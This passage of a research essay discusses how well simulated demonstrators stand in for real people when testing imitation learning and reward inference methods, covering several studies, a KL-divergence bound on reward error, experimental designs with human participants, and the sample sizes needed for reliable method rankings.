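In some recent experiments, the same method performed best under most kinds of simulated error. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, trained five imitation methods on demonstrations from 20 people and three simulated demonstrators. The tasks were crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart and driving round a track. Two of the simulated demonstrators added random noise to every optimal action, while the third acted optimally most of the time and added noise to its other actions.

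The paper's own method did best with people and with both constantly noisy simulated demonstrators. Another method, BCND, sometimes beat it with the simulated demonstrator that was usually optimal. BCND favours the most common action, which for that demonstrator is the optimal one. A tester who used only that demonstrator could have picked BCND, which did worse with people.

Sagheb and Losey point out that simulated demonstrations can have a similar average reward to human ones without containing similar mistakes. The human demonstrations averaged 12.3 at the intersection and 30.3 on the cart, while the simulated ones averaged 13.1 and 26.6.

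*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reports a larger gap between methods on human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The paper's method learned from these demonstrations, while the comparison methods "appear unable to learn". That result averages just three seeds.

*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) controls for more of the differences between human and synthetic data. It compares robot policies trained on human demonstrations with policies trained on demonstrations produced with the help of a language model. The number of episodes, source of starting states and training budget were the same for both, and the synthetic set contained only successful attempts. The policies trained on synthetic data succeeded in 56.7% of trials, compared with 97.7% for those trained on human data.

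The synthetic and human demonstrators visibly differed in how they moved the arm. On one group of tasks, the researchers limited the synthetic demonstrator's speed and rotation to levels measured in people and regenerated the data. Success rose from 55.3% to 60.2%, closing less than an eighth of the gap. The most obvious difference between two demonstrators may therefore explain little of the difference in results. The experiment compares datasets rather than methods, so it doesn't show whether a ranking of methods would change.

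### How wrong a model of people can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied when small differences between a simulated demonstrator and a person lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. They measured the error in the assumed model by the KL divergence of the person's action probabilities from the model's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

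Their negative result covers any environment with continuous actions and any set of recordings. For any limit on the divergence, however small, some demonstrator stays within the limit in every state and still causes a squared reward error of more than half the largest possible. The proof builds a demonstrator that, if the true reward is one particular reward, strongly prefers exactly the recorded actions. The preferred intervals are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence. But the recordings contain only those actions, so a learner with the ordinary model misinterprets every one.

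No real person is likely to behave like this. The demonstrator would have to favour one exact action and almost never take the actions right next to it. Hong and colleagues therefore add an assumption called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the reward parameters θ change, by at least a constant c. On average over datasets, the error then satisfies

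E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence,

where θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ the inferred one. The divergence is an average over the states that the person visits.

If the dataset is large, no model can fit the person's actions better on average than the person's own probabilities do. Under the wrong model, the inferred reward can therefore fit better than the true reward by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, a true reward at distance d from the inferred one fits worse by at least cd² / 2, so cd² / 2 cannot exceed the divergence.

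For example, suppose a person chooses between two actions 80% and 20% of the time, the model predicts 70% and 30%, and c is 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.026, which limits the squared error to 0.10 and the error to 0.32. If the model predicted 79% and 21%, the limit on the error would be 0.035. Halving the divergence lowers this limit by only 29%, because the bound applies to the squared error.

The assumption can fail even in an ordinary gridworld. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 example in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that the recordings identify a single best reward, which excludes the ambiguity that shaping causes. The bound is of little use when the mismatch is large. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour gives every slip a probability of 0, so a person who ever slips has an infinite divergence from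 its model. The bound is therefore compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a badly wrong model can be worse than no inference.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated biases and then on human data from Lunar Lander. The unknown reward parameter was the landing pad's position, a number between 0 and 1. The game had three versions, each with the pad in a different place, and ten people played. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle.

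The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten people's pooled trajectories and used it as the demonstrator. The learner's model of the demonstrator followed that policy with probability α and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As α rose, the model diverged less from the demonstrator, and the error in the inferred pad position fell. A small divergence never led to a large error. The paper reports the sizes of the errors only in plots.

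This is encouraging, but the demonstrator was again a program. Cloning pooled data removes differences between people and any dependence of their behavior on what they did earlier. The learner's model also improved by mixing in more of the demonstrator itself, which guarantees that it approaches the truth. Researchers who refine a model of people have no such guarantee. The experiment tests one method as its model improves and doesn't compare the rankings of several methods.

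### Keeping a known reward with real people

A tester can't look up real people's rewards or, as Chan and colleagues point out, choose their biases. The tester therefore can't give the learner the demonstrator's true program, which was the most useful reference point in the grid of demonstrators and assumptions.

It is still possible to keep some of the hidden-reward test.

| Design | What the tester keeps | What the tester loses |
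|---|---|---|
| Tell people a reward and pay them by it | A programmed reward for regret and distance | The person's own preferences, and certainty that the person pursued the stated reward |
| Let people do the task their own way and have judges rate the learned behaviour | Behaviour that reflects what people want | Regret, distance and a control trained on the true reward |
| Train a program to imitate people | The demonstrator's exact probabilities | Memory, individual differences and anything the imitation misses |

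In the payment design, the tester writes a reward, explains it to people, lets them practise and pays them in proportion to their return. The learner sees only the recordings. It is best to assign different rewards to different people at random, as in the small-scale test with three landing pads. With four possible rewards, a learner that ignores the recordings picks the right one 25% of the time, so the tester can also measure success by comparing the learner's accuracy with 25%, without training any policy.

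Paying people for points does not remove their other motives. If each point is worth one cent and another minute of careful work would earn five points, many people would rather finish early. A learner that infers a dislike of effort would then describe them accurately without recovering the programmed reward. Sagheb and Losey paid their participants $20 an hour whatever their score, which gives even less reason to pursue the last few points. People may also misunderstand the scoring rule, so the tester should ask them to compare a few example outcomes before recording starts. The design only works for rewards that people can understand from an explanation and keep in mind while acting.

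Human judges are useful for tasks where nobody can write the reward down. The tester freezes each inferred reward, retrains a policy on it and shows judges pairs of recordings without naming the methods. The demonstrators can be the judges, so that the ratings reflect their own taste rather than somebody else's. Judges see only what the policy does, so a reward with a false peak that the policy never reached would get a good rating, just as it gets zero regret. When the ratings are bad, the tester cannot check whether the policy training was at fault by training a control policy on the true reward, because that reward is not available.

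Both robomimic and MAGICAL use a program to check success, which is a compromise. The check is objective, and most people would agree with its results, but it scores a clumsy success the same as a graceful one.

### How large a study would have to be

Four methods are too few for a convincing rank correlation. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in 24. The table shows the approximate correlation needed for significance at the usual 5% level, and how uncertain a measured correlation of 0.8 would be on a single task.

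| Methods | Correlation needed | 95% interval around 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | even 1 is not enough | |
| 6 | 0.89 | −0.07 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.54 to 0.92 |

More tasks help as well, because each one gives a separate correlation. If these correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, their average over ten tasks has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. With two tasks, the margin is wider than the whole range from −1 to 1. A reasonable minimum is therefore about ten methods on ten tasks. The methods have to differ substantially, since the scores of ten AIRL variants may rise and fall together.

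Such a study would take little compute or money. It needs 2,000 retrained policies if it includes both kinds of demonstrator, runs IRL five times per case and retrains two policies on each reward. That is less than 1% of the number of agents that Orsini and colleagues trained. Sagheb and Losey's sessions covered four tasks in at most an hour. At that rate, 20 people could demonstrate ten tasks each in about 50 hours in total, for $1,000 in pay.

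The simulated demonstrators should match the people in average return, number of recordings and starting states, so that a difference in skill is not mistaken for a difference between people and programs. The tester should include several kinds of simulated demonstrator, because a ranking of IRL methods may hold for people when it comes from a biased demonstrator but not when it comes from an optimal one. To get a confidence interval for the correlation between simulated and human results, the tester can resample whole people and whole IRL runs rather than individual steps, since steps from the same person are not independent.

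The correlation between simulated and human rankings should be judged against the correlation between two groups of people. Their rankings won't agree perfectly either, because people differ and training varies by chance. The tester can estimate the correlation between groups by randomly splitting the participants into two halves and ranking the methods on each. If the halves correlate at 0.7, a simulated demonstrator whose ranking correlates at 0.65 with either half predicts the results almost as well as another group of people would.
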